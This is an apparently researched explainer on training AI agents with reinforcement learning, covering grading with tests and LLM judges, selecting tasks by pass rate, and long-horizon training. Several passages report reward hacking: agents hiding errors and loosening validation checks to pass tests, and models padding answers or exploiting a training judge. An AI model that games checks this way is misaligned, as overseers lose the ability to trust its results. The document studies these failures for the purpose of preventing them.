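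Because judges can agree and still be wrong, a review agent also studies attempts by stronger and weaker models. It revises rubric items that reject valid work or accept incomplete work. The team adds checks for unintended changes and tests each rubric on fake solutions that look right but don't complete the task. During training, an earlier version of MiMo-V2.6 scores attempts on Xiaomi's own machines, which helps keep the scoring stable.

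Another kind of hybrid withholds judged credit until the programmatic checks pass. For some coding tasks, Xiaomi sets

R = R_test × S_solution × S_behaviour

where R_test is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The other two factors are a judge's scores for the quality of the code and for how carefully the agent worked. A passing rollout with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.72, one with 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.30, and a failing rollout gets 0 however elegant its code. The agent can therefore keep learning when every rollout passes. The formula adds nothing when every rollout fails, and Xiaomi uses it only on tasks with high pass rates.

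On the remaining coding tasks, when a group contains both passes and failures, a judge compares the rollouts and shifts credit from the clumsier passes to the better ones. If four of eight rollouts pass, each pass starts with an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, since Xiaomi doesn't divide by the standard deviation here. If the judge gives the passes quality factors of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, their total advantage would fall from 2 to 1.5, so the training program multiplies by 2/1.5 to restore it. The better passes end up with 0.67 each and the others with 0.33, before some final adjustments.

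Xiaomi trained the smaller model with and without this comparison. Without it, rollouts grew rapidly longer, and the agent increasingly hid errors and relaxed validation checks to pass the tests. With it, the pass rate kept improving and the agent tended to make smaller, more precise changes. This is good evidence that adding judgement to tests can help, at least in programming. Scores on a benchmark of office workflows also rose during training, but Xiaomi reports no comparison that isolates the effect of the mixed rubrics.

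Tencent divides grading by type of task in *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), a report on its Yuanbao search agent. Programs match fixed answers and run code. Trained models check whether a free-form answer means the same as the reference, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scores search responses.

Judging adds a noticeable but manageable cost. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, and grading accounted for 12.7% of that, or about $330,000. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small run of 50 training steps that cost about $12 in judge fees.

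For the sales report, the developer could give credit for the memo only if the company total is right and the report meets the two conditions already required for partial credit. The agent would learn little about writing while it still fails most of these checks, so the developer should either add the memo's score later or train memo-writing separately by giving the agent finished spreadsheets.

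### How closely judges agree with experts

Raw agreement flatters a judge, because two graders who guess will often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, a judge matched experts on 79.4% of rubric items. Guessing would have produced agreement on about half of them, so the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59. Experts also disagree with one another. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional questions, the two best judges agreed with experts about as well as two experts agreed with each other, with kappas of about 0.60 and 0.59 respectively.

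LLM judges agree less with people on matters of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five judges with three people on the same answers. Agreement between judges and people was 88% of the agreement among the people for the quality of the work, but 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics. The best judge matched the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall preferences, with a kappa of 0.44, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025).

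A rubric can narrow the gap. *iRULER* (2026) compared essay scores with those of two experienced teachers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.88 with a rubric and 0.76 without one. Averages can still hide poor performance on the items that matter most. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which 18 judges were between 56% and 85% accurate on difficult, disputed rubric items, where guessing would have given 50%. The developer should measure agreement for each item in the memo rubric, because a judge may recognise a mention of the northern correction nearly every time and still be poor at spotting unsupported causes.

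### How judges go wrong

Judges tend to favour long answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on the same medical rubrics, separately with each of five judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, so the choice of judge could double the gain. Its average answer also grew from 1,610 characters before training to 3,869 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 4,742 with gpt-oss-120b. With GPT-4o-mini, adding a length penalty cut the average to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. The test cut off very long answers, which may explain part of that rise.

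The rubric itself can encourage padding. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined rubrics in which 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something. After a model was trained with a strong judge, a panel of leading models using the rubrics preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. The memo rubric's word limit and its item against unsupported causes are meant to counter this.

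Judges also give credit too easily. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited items into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge gave credit when the answer met only part of the requirement. In the second, it treated something the answer only implied as stated. In the third, it accepted a related point in place of the right one. Items with a single, specific requirement leave less room for these errors, but a stronger judge helps more. GPT-4o-mini matched the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while gpt-oss-120b matched it on 92% of both.

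Tone affects the verdict as well. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites findings that judges lower scores for expressions of uncertainty and raise them for appeals to authority. An honest memo that calls a cause uncertain could therefore score lower than one that asserts it. In the paper's own example, a judge that could inspect the database it was grading confirmed that all 200 rows had moved correctly, but failed the work after reading a false assessment attributed to an expert. In tests with images, *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that plausible explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

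Showing a judge the agent's reasoning can improve or worsen its judgement. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested judges on factual questions that a model had answered correctly only 23.2% of the time. A weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with the reasoning, but it became too strict and rejected about 44% of the correct answers. For the memo, it is safer to give the judge the finished text, the spreadsheet and the emails without the agent's reasoning.

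Adding judges helps only if the developer uses their disagreements. When Liu and colleagues averaged two judges' scores, the trained model did worse than with the better judge alone (0.307 against 0.338). They then set the advantage to zero for the roughly 5% of rollouts on which the judges disagreed most, and the result rose to 0.347.

### When judgement beats a checkable stand-in

Instead of using a judge, a developer could reward something easy to check, such as whether a memo names all five regions and stays under 400 words. To compare this check with a judge, the developer can collect 50 memos that experts consider good and 50 that they consider bad. Suppose the check accepts 45 of the good memos and 40 of the bad ones, while the judge accepts 40 of the good and 12 of the bad. The measure J, from the analysis of grading errors, is the share of good work accepted minus the share of bad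 work accepted. It is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 for the check and 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56 for the judge. The judge is a much better reward, even though it rejects more good memos.

As with any grader, the developer has to repeat the comparison with new memos as the agent changes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes runs in which the training judge's scores kept rising after a stronger judge's scores had begun to fall, because the agent had learned to produce what the training judge scored highly. If J falls sharply, the developer should stop relying on the judge.

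A program is a better choice than an LLM judge when it can check nearly everything that matters. In Xiaomi's cybersecurity tasks, the agent must trigger one particular bug. The team rejected LLM judges because they gave different verdicts on the same attempt, and instead used a program that compares the bug type and crash location with those in the original error report. If neither a judge nor a stand-in can separate good memos from bad ones, the developer should leave the memo out of the reward and teach memo writing through supervised training on good examples.

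## Selecting tasks of the right difficulty

The agent learns nothing from a task if every attempt at it gets the same score, even if the grader is perfect. Before training on the 240 tasks in the sales office, the developer therefore needs to know how often the current policy succeeds at each one. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that keeping only the hardest tasks is a mistake, because a task the policy always fails is as useless as one it always solves.

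### Why uncertain outcomes teach the most

Suppose a rollout earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is p. A success lies 1 − p above the average and a failure lies p below it. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the product p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds.

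*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) connects this variance to the size of the training update. The paper analyses a simple method that subtracts p from each rollout's reward and multiplies the result by a gradient, the change in the weights that would make that rollout more likely. If the gradients for successes and failures are roughly similar in size, the average squared update rises and falls with p(1 − p). The proof allows the gradients to vary somewhat, so the update could peak at a success rate somewhat above or below 50%.

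GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which makes updates more similar in size across groups that contain both successes and failures. In a group of eight attempts, the average absolute advantage is 0.66 with one success and 1 with four. Every advantage is zero when all the scores are the same, so a task's pass rate matters under GRPO mainly because it determines how often a group has mixed results.

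### What this means for compute

The chance that a group of n rollouts has mixed results is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For groups of eight, this gives:

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Groups with mixed results | Average rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 0.02 | 15% | 54 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 34% | 24 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 14 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 94% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | 8.1 |

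A task with a 2% pass rate needs nearly seven times as many rollouts as one with a 50% pass rate to produce a useful group, meaning one with both passes and failures. The number needed hardly changes between 30% and 70%, so there is no need to aim for exactly 50%. Some training programs discard groups in which every rollout gets the same result and sample new ones until the batch is full, but the discarded rollouts still use compute. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run with more than 100 million rollouts, so the waste can be large.

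At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 rollouts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%. Splitting the rollouts into eight groups of eight doesn't change that chance, but GRPO then uses fewer of the failures. In one group of 64, a lone success has an advantage of +7.9 and all 63 failures contribute to the update. In a group of eight, it has an advantage of +2.65, and the 56 rollouts in the other groups don't contribute because their advantages are all zero.

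### Thresholds that developers use

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The second rule is looser, since one success in 128 is a pass rate of 0.8%. A task with a true pass rate of 2% would also fail the 64-rollout test 27% of the time by chance.

One interviewee suggested replacing a task with a harder one once its pass rate reaches about 70%. By then, the agent has less left to learn from the task. This is a better reason to replace it than the variance in pass/fail outcomes, which is the same at a 70% pass rate as at 30%.

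The same interviewee recommended mixing tasks that the agent solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, because it may learn to solve the 0% tasks during training. This is more likely if the tasks share skills, which another interviewee also wanted. For example, an agent that learns to look for corrections in a one-region report can do the same in a five-region report that it previously always got wrong.

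Screening for difficulty can remove most of the candidate tasks. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes an agent model called ROME, started with about 60,000 candidates and kept about 2,000 of moderate difficulty. The team estimated pass rates using several strong open models and its own model after supervised training. Other models' pass rates are only a rough guide to how hard a task is for the model being trained, and that model's own pass rates go out of date as it improves.

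A developer can use fewer rollouts by stopping at a task's first success. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) notes that one success is enough to show that a pass rate is above zero. With a limit of 64 rollouts, a task with a 30% pass rate would need 3.3 on average, and a task with a 2% pass rate about 36. Predicting difficulty from the task itself would take even less compute, but *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that a predictor can score well on a standard accuracy measure while estimating the difficulty of individual tasks poorly. Such predictions are best used to decide which tasks to test first.

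### Telling an impossible task from a hard one

A run of failures is weak evidence that a task is impossible. An agent with a 31% pass rate on a task will fail eight attempts in a row about 5% of the time, and an agent with a 4.6% pass rate will fail 64 in a row about as often. Further failures lower the highest plausible pass rate but can't show that it is zero.

The developer's reference solution can't show whether an agent could solve a task that has a 0% pass rate. For example, if the inbox were missing an email with a correction the agent needs, the reference solution would still pass. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore accepted a 0% pass rate only if a second person had solved the task without seeing the answer.

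*ProgAgent* (2026) uses a separate agent to check tasks before measuring their difficulty. The agent wrote and ran its own solution to each task, then checked that the tools, starting state and grader fit the instruction. The team repaired faulty tasks and audited them again. To measure difficulty, it ran eight rollouts at each of four task sizes. It kept the 215 of 250 tasks whose pass rates were above 0% and below 80% at every size.

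*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) also checks quality before difficulty. LLM judges first use rubrics to flag flawed environments, and a capable agent then attempts the rest. About 3,500 of 14,399 environments passed both checks. Environments that passed only the first check appear sound but too hard, so a developer could save them for a stronger policy.

Failed rollouts can show what went wrong. If the agent works carefully and reaches the same total in most of them, but the grader rejects it, the answer key may be wrong. If the software crashed, the failure is not evidence about the agent's ability. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) excludes such crashes from the update but keeps valid rollouts that the agent failed to finish. A developer should do the same when measuring pass rates, or an unreliable server will make easy tasks look impossible.

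A hint can also help the developer find out why an agent fails a task. Suppose the agent never gets the northern total right, so the developer mentions the correcting email in the instruction. If the agent now succeeds, the task is possible and the hard part is finding the email. The developer can also use the version with the hint as an easier training task.

High pass rates also need checking, because the answer may have leaked or the model may remember it. For expensive web-search tasks, *Efficient Agentic Reasoning* has a strong model answer from memory and removes questions the model gets right too often. In the sales office, the developer could delete the regional emails and run the task again. If the agent still reports $421,000 for the north, it is getting the figure from somewhere else.

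### RLVE: raising the level as the model improves

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, adjust difficulty during training. They built 400 environments by hand, each with a program that generates problems at any chosen level and another that checks the answers. In a sorting environment, for example, a higher level means a longer list. The method keeps a separate range of levels for each environment:

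1. Training starts with only level 0.
2. For each new problem, the program picks a level at random from the current range.
3. It records the share of correct rollouts at the highest level.
4. After enough rollouts, it adds a harder level if that share is at least 90%. It then restarts the count.
5. If the range has become too wide, it drops the lowest level.

With a maximum width of four levels, a model that reaches level 5 practises on levels 2 to 5. Each level is meant to require the skills of the level below it, just as sorting eleven numbers requires being able to sort ten. In the sales office, the level could be the number of complications in a month's records.

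To test whether adjusting the level helps, Zeng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and multiplication with fixed ranges of levels. With only levels 0 and 1, the model eventually mastered everything and no group had mixed results. With levels 0 to 100, some groups still had mixed results, but far fewer than with RLVE, and the model learned less. They then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the highest level reached ranged from 0 to 12 depending on the environment, so it would be hard to choose one range in advance. A fixed range of 0 to 20 gave worse results than RLVE for all four models.

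In the paper's best-known result, about 1,100 GPU-hours of RLVE raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. The model had stopped improving on its original training data, and another 3,600 GPU-hours of the original training added 0.49 points. The two runs used different problems as well as different ways of setting difficulty, so the tests against fixed difficulty ranges are better evidence for adaptive difficulty. The RLVE problems are all puzzles that the model solves without tools. Office tasks, by contrast, rarely have a single setting that reliably makes them harder.

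### GenEnv: training a model to set the tasks

Guo and colleagues replace the difficulty setting with a second language model that writes tasks. This generator produces a batch of task variations, along with a way to check the answers, and the agent attempts them. The generator's own reward is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where p̂ is the agent's success rate on the batch and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from the target of 50%. With an illustrative β of 10, the generator would earn 1 at a 50% success rate, 0.41 at 20% and 0.08 at zero.

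GRPO then updates the agent. The generator is trained with supervised learning on its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned higher rewards, and batches with a success rate outside 40–60% are skipped. Both models then start another round. The agent's success rate on generated tasks began at 13.8% but stayed roughly between 40% and 60% for most of training. The average length of its answers grew from 137 to 204 tokens, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the tasks were getting harder.

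With GenEnv, a 7-billion-parameter agent improved from an average of 33.0 to 53.6 on five benchmarks. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, it rose from 14.2% to 54.5%. The effect of the difficulty target is clearer from a comparison with an untrained generator that also wrote new tasks throughout training. GenEnv beat it by 12.3%. In validation, GenEnv scored 0.458, against 0.438 for an agent trained on 3.3 times as much synthetic data that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance.

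These results are weak evidence about long jobs, because the team split the ALFWorld tasks into single steps and scored each turn of BFCL separately. The generator's reward also has a loophole. Since p̂ is an average over a batch, the generator could reach 50% by making half its tasks trivial and half impossible, and the agent would learn nothing from either half under GRPO. A developer can close the loophole by measuring each task's pass rate separately. Model-generated tasks and answers may also be wrong, which is one reason Zeng and colleagues built their environments by hand.

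### When an uncertain task isn't worth learning

Suppose the simulated manager chooses at random whether to count orders by order date or delivery date, and refuses to say which. The agent will succeed about half the time however long it trains, so the task has the highest possible reward variance but nothing to learn. An LLM judge that gives different scores to equally good memos creates the same problem. The ROME team removed tasks with unstable environments for a similar reason.

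A rare success can also be a lucky guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained two small models on mathematics problems sorted by how often the model solved them in eight attempts. Problems of medium difficulty helped most, and easy and medium problems together worked better than the full set. The paper also trained a model on one problem at a time. Some problems it had failed in all eight attempts improved its performance, but many lowered it, sometimes below its level before training. In one case, the model answered a geometry question with only "40", and the grader accepted it. GRPO strongly reinforces a lone success like this, so hard tasks need answers that are difficult to guess.

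Difficulty ratings from people or models differ from pass rates and may not predict training value at all. For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues trained a model to rate tasks as easy, medium or hard. An expert model solved 58.6%, 41.0% and 17.0% of them respectively, so the ratings reflected difficulty. But when the team trained small models on successful rollouts from four levels of rising difficulty, the models scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, with no clear trend, so harder examples aren't automatically better. This doesn't contradict the p(1 − p) rule, because the training was supervised and reward variance plays no part in it.

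*Beyond Solvability* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. It compared mathematics and logic tasks that had the same initial pass rate but on which the model improved by different amounts in a short trial run. In all six comparisons, training on the tasks with more improvement gave better results. The largest gap was among mathematics tasks that the model initially solved only about 0.15% of the time, where the best accuracy was 43.4% with the tasks that had improved more and 33.8% with the others. A strict minimum pass rate of 2% would have excluded both groups.

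Zhou and colleagues turned this into a selection method. They train briefly on a small sample, about 3% of the mathematics tasks, and measure the pass rate on every task before and after. A task's score is its room for improvement multiplied by its gain, with any fall counted as zero. A task that goes from 20% to 50% scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and one that goes from 70% to 90% scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A task that stays at 50%, like the one with the secretive manager, scores zero. They then train on high-scoring tasks more often but never drop any task completely.

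For two models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this method raised the best mathematics accuracy by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points over random selection, and matched random selection's best result in 66% and 60% of the training steps. *PAC* (2026) similarly chooses between types of task by combining the recent size of the advantages with measured progress. There is little evidence for either method on agents, but a developer can apply the same idea to the sales office by training briefly on a few dozen tasks and checking which of the 240 pass rates have changed.

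## Training on long tasks

A task can have a low pass rate even if every step in it is easy. Suppose the sales agent gets each action right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the report. A report that takes 100 actions succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 99.9% per action, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Longer tasks also slow training and make rewards less informative. Developers can reduce these problems in several ways, but each depends on an assumption about the task.

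### Compounding error and repair

An agent that gets each step right with probability p gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ, provided that mistakes are independent and permanent.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost 0 | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |

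Most mistakes in the sales office aren't permanent, though. An agent that types $412,000 for the northern region can find the correcting email later and change the cell. If 1% of steps go wrong and the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. The chance of success over 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%, so learning to recover can help as much as making 90% fewer mistakes.

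*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 27 billion parameters on 20 data-processing tasks of 16 actions each. On the later steps, the model picked the expected action about 82% of the time. If that rate held throughout, the formula would predict success on about 4% of the tasks. The model made at least one invalid call in every attempt but still finished 16 of the 20 tasks. Mistakes did little harm because the software rejected invalid calls without changing any data and allowed 32 calls per task.

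The formula works better for actions that nobody can undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which the agent changed something outside its own workspace only twice, when it renamed an account and when it sent a message to the wrong person. The sales agent can't undo emailing the report to management, so checking the totals is most useful just before it sends the email.

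The formula can also be too optimistic. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined school mathematics problems into chains in which each answer supplies a number for the next problem. Their 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. The formula predicts that it would solve 0.828² ≈ 68.6% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1%. They explain the gap by modelling the success rate on each later step as p × σ, where p is the accuracy on a single problem and σ is the reliability of carrying results forward. Here σ is 0.351/0.686 ≈ 0.51, so the model solved about half as many two-problem chains as accuracy alone would predict.

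Some of that gap could arise because the new numbers make the later problems harder. *R-Horizon* (2025) avoids this by keeping the original numbers. If the first answer is 12 and the second problem contains the number 7, the chained version replaces the 7 with "the first answer minus 5", so a correct first answer restores the original problem. DeepSeek-R1 still fell from 87.3% on single problems from the 2025 AIME competition to 24.6% on chains of five. If its errors were independent, it would have scored about 51% on the chains. Models often rechecked the current problem but missed errors in earlier ones, and many stopped before answering every problem.

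Agents may also repeat the same mistakes instead of making them at random, which makes retries less useful. On one puzzle in *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical programs, an agent followed the same path in 10 of 12 retries.

### Other costs of length

With an outcome reward, each rollout produces one score, so 10,000 actions yield 500 scores on 20-action tasks but only 50 on 200-action tasks. Many of those 50 may be useless, because GRPO needs groups of rollouts that include both passes and failures. If an agent gets each action right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it passes a 20-action task 36% of the time, and about 97% of groups of eight rollouts have mixed results. On a 100-action task, its pass rate falls to 0.6%, and only about 5% of groups have mixed results.

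Each score also covers more decisions. If the agent fails after 50 actions, GRPO discourages all 50, including the correct ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit within a rollout, warns that there is no general formula for how much noise this adds, because it depends on the policy and the task. The survey also describes a study in which agents that received feedback only at the end settled into repetitive, safe behaviour.

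Long rollouts also take more time. If seven rollouts in a group finish in ten minutes and the eighth takes an hour, the program can't compute the group's advantages until the eighth finishes. During a long rollout, emails and query results also fill the context window, which is the amount of text a model can process at once. When the window is full, the scaffold has to remove or shorten some of that text.

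A developer shouldn't judge a task's length from rollouts alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. In *LongPuzzleBench*, the AI model Astra solved a puzzle from a given position in 65 changes, while a person took 431 changes and 17 restarts. The shortest successful rollout is a better guide to how long a task has to be.

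### Experiments that vary the length

Long tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so a lower score doesn't show that length is the cause. To isolate the effect of length, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that required the same decision rules and the same kind of reasoning but different numbers of actions. Reinforcement learning became severely unstable on the longer versions. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of finding a successful sequence of actions and of telling which actions contributed to its success.

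One of their tasks was Sudoku, where a puzzle with more empty cells needs more actions. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that performance collapsed during training on the longer puzzles when the agent filled one cell at a time. Letting it fill several cells in one action prevented the collapse. An agent trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could then solve puzzles with 45.

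Kim and colleagues call this horizon generalization. A simple explanation is that errors compound. An agent that fills each Sudoku cell correctly 95% of the time would complete 25 cells in 28% of attempts and 45 cells in 10%. If training on short puzzles raises its accuracy to 99%, it would complete them in 78% and 64% of attempts, even though it has never practised on a long puzzle. But the agents did not learn to solve puzzles that required techniques missing from their training. The strongest evidence comes from Sudoku and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, where the rules are fixed and nothing unexpected happens. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* also found benefits on web navigation, which is closer to office work.

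Nie and colleagues found much worse generalization. In their tasks, an agent transforms tables by sorting rows, removing rows or changing columns. At each step, it sees the tables made so far and two possible operations, then has to choose the right operation and write the tool call. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 200 four-step workflows, then tested it on 20 new workflows of each length.

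| Training and view of the tables | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, all tables shown | 2/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Trained on 4 steps, all tables shown | 20/20 | 5/20 | 0/20 |
| Trained on 4 steps, only the needed tables shown | – | 20/20 | 18/20 |
| Trained on the tested length, all tables shown | 20/20 | 20/20 | 17/20 |

Accumulated mistakes explain at most part of the failures. Nie and colleagues also tested single decisions, putting the agent in a correct intermediate state each time. After the fourth step of a 16-step workflow, it chose correctly 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing between two options. When it could see only the tables it needed, it chose correctly 98.3% of the time. The agent knew the operations but couldn't apply them when longer workflows crowded its view.

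The compact view also revealed part of the answer, because the test software selected the tables needed for the next step. Naming those tables while showing all of them raised success on 16-step tasks from 0 to 7 out of 20, so the hint explains only part of the improvement. The experiment shows that a perfect score on short tasks is weak evidence about performance on longer ones, but it used supervised training with the correct action given at every step, so it can't show how well reinforcement learning would have done.

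### Starting short

A warm start requires successful long rollouts, but these may not fit in the model's context window. *KLong* (2026), which describes an agent for very long tasks, splits long rollouts into pieces for supervised training. It then uses reinforcement learning in stages with progressively longer time limits.

*AgentGym-RL* (2025) instead raises a limit on the number of interactions with the environment as training proceeds. The short early rollouts take less compute and are easier to learn from, but the agent must be able to finish some tasks within the early limit. If the full sales report needs at least 40 actions, every rollout scores zero under a limit of 20. The developer would have to begin with smaller tasks, such as one region's total.

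Developers who lack long tasks can build them from short ones, as Motwani and colleagues did. They trained their model on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer. They compared this with other schedules that used the same amount of compute:

| Training | One problem | Chain of two | Chain of three | Chain of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
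| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Short chains first | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Training on single problems barely helped with chains. When training started with short chains, accuracy on single problems rose only from 82.8% to 86.0%, but σ for the second step, which is accuracy on two-problem chains divided by the square of single-problem accuracy, rose from 0.51 to 0.585/0.860² ≈ 0.79. Most of the improvement on two-problem chains therefore came from carrying results forward. The gains shrank quickly as chains got longer, and the model solved only 2.2% of eight-problem chains, which were longer than any in its training.

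*h1* uses a simplified mathematical model to explain why the order of task lengths matters. The number of rollouts needed for a useful update is inversely proportional to the chance of success. An agent that has an 80% chance of completing each step has a 33% chance of completing five steps and a 1.2% chance of completing 20, so the longer task needs about 28 times as many rollouts. If the agent trains on the full length from the start, the number of rollouts needed therefore grows exponentially with length. If it masters each length before moving on, most rollouts reach the new step, and the number needed grows only in proportion to the length. The proof assumes that the agent doesn't forget earlier steps and that each depth has a separate skill.

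The poor result for mixed lengths may not generalize. *R-Horizon* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, either singly or in chains. The model's average accuracy on chained tests was 20.1% before this training. It rose to 21.3% with training on single problems, 43.2% with chains of four, and 43.1% with a mixture of one to four problems. The team kept only chains it expected the model to solve more than a quarter of the time. Mixing lengths may therefore work if the agent can already solve some of the longest tasks.

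Both experiments used mathematics that a model can do in a single response, without tools. A developer could chain office tasks in the same way, for example by using one region's reconciled total to set the next region's budget. But a made-up link teaches the agent only to copy a number forward, not to notice that an early assumption was wrong.

### Larger actions and subgoals

Developers can also reduce the number of steps an agent must take without changing the result, for example by giving it a tool that writes a whole spreadsheet column at once. Kim and colleagues found that combining steps into larger actions made training more stable. WisPaper reports that larger actions worked better when the agent could choose how many steps to combine.

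Carrying out many actions at once assumes that the agent needs no new information partway through. If it writes 200 figures at once and the tenth is in the wrong currency, it can't see the problem until it has written them all. *PACE* (2026) trains a policy to decide how many actions to carry out before looking at the environment again. For exact calculations, a tool can do all the steps. The conference slides *When extended reasoning fails* recommend handing such work to a program once it involves between 19 and 31 changes of state, because beyond that point the model begins to describe states that don't exist.

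Subgoals divide the job into parts that the agent completes one at a time, such as reconciling each region. They have to be the right size. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that if every subgoal ends after one turn, the agent behaves exactly as it would without subgoals. If subgoals last too long, they don't all fit in the rollout. With a limit of 50 actions, for example, five subgoals can average at most ten actions each. Subgoals also have to be achievable, and the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that a plan is only as good as the check on whether each step can be done. Rewarding the agent for each subgoal would be a process reward, which has its own problems.

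Experiments with simulated robots also support shortening tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on recordings of up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. All four failed completely on the hardest task, moving eight cubes, and a much larger model didn't solve it either. Methods that shortened the horizon learned substantially more from the same data. But Park and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to a technique that many methods of this kind use, though not all four of these. It learns to predict future reward at each step from its own prediction for the next step, so errors build up along the chain. GRPO makes no such predictions. The result is a reason to expect that more data alone will help less than hoped on long tasks, but it is weak evidence of how much a language model would benefit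 from larger actions.

### Summarising and storing context

When a rollout no longer fits in the context window, the scaffold can replace old text with a summary or let the agent save notes in a file. A summary works only if its writer knows what will matter later. A summary of the first 30 emails might record $412,000 for the northern region but omit who sent the figure, so the agent would have trouble matching it with a later correction. The agent loses less information if its notes record which email each figure came from and it has a tool for reopening those emails.

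The context an agent sees during training can also change what it learns. Nie and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 16-step workflows, showing it only the tables needed for the next step. In each of three training runs, it completed all 50 test workflows with this restricted view but none when it could see every table. An 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way completed 49 with the restricted view and none with every table visible. When they trained the larger model with every table visible, it completed all 50 in both views.

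Mixing the two views in training didn't solve the problem. In a small trial, the smaller model completed all ten tasks in the compact view but only one in the full view. A developer should therefore train the sales agent with the summarising method it will use at work, and retest it if that method changes. Simple rules for discarding text can fail too. When only the two newest tables were kept, the model trained on four steps failed all 20 attempts at 16 steps.

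### Recovery and over-persistence

Long rollouts contain behaviour that short ones lack, such as diagnosing a command that failed half an hour earlier. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, measured what an agent gains from training on more of each rollout. They trained several versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the same set of about 59,000 terminal rollouts by a stronger model, cutting the rollouts off after a different number of tokens for each version. They gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench 1.0.

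| Tokens kept per rollout | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10 hours | 78 | 24 | 61 |
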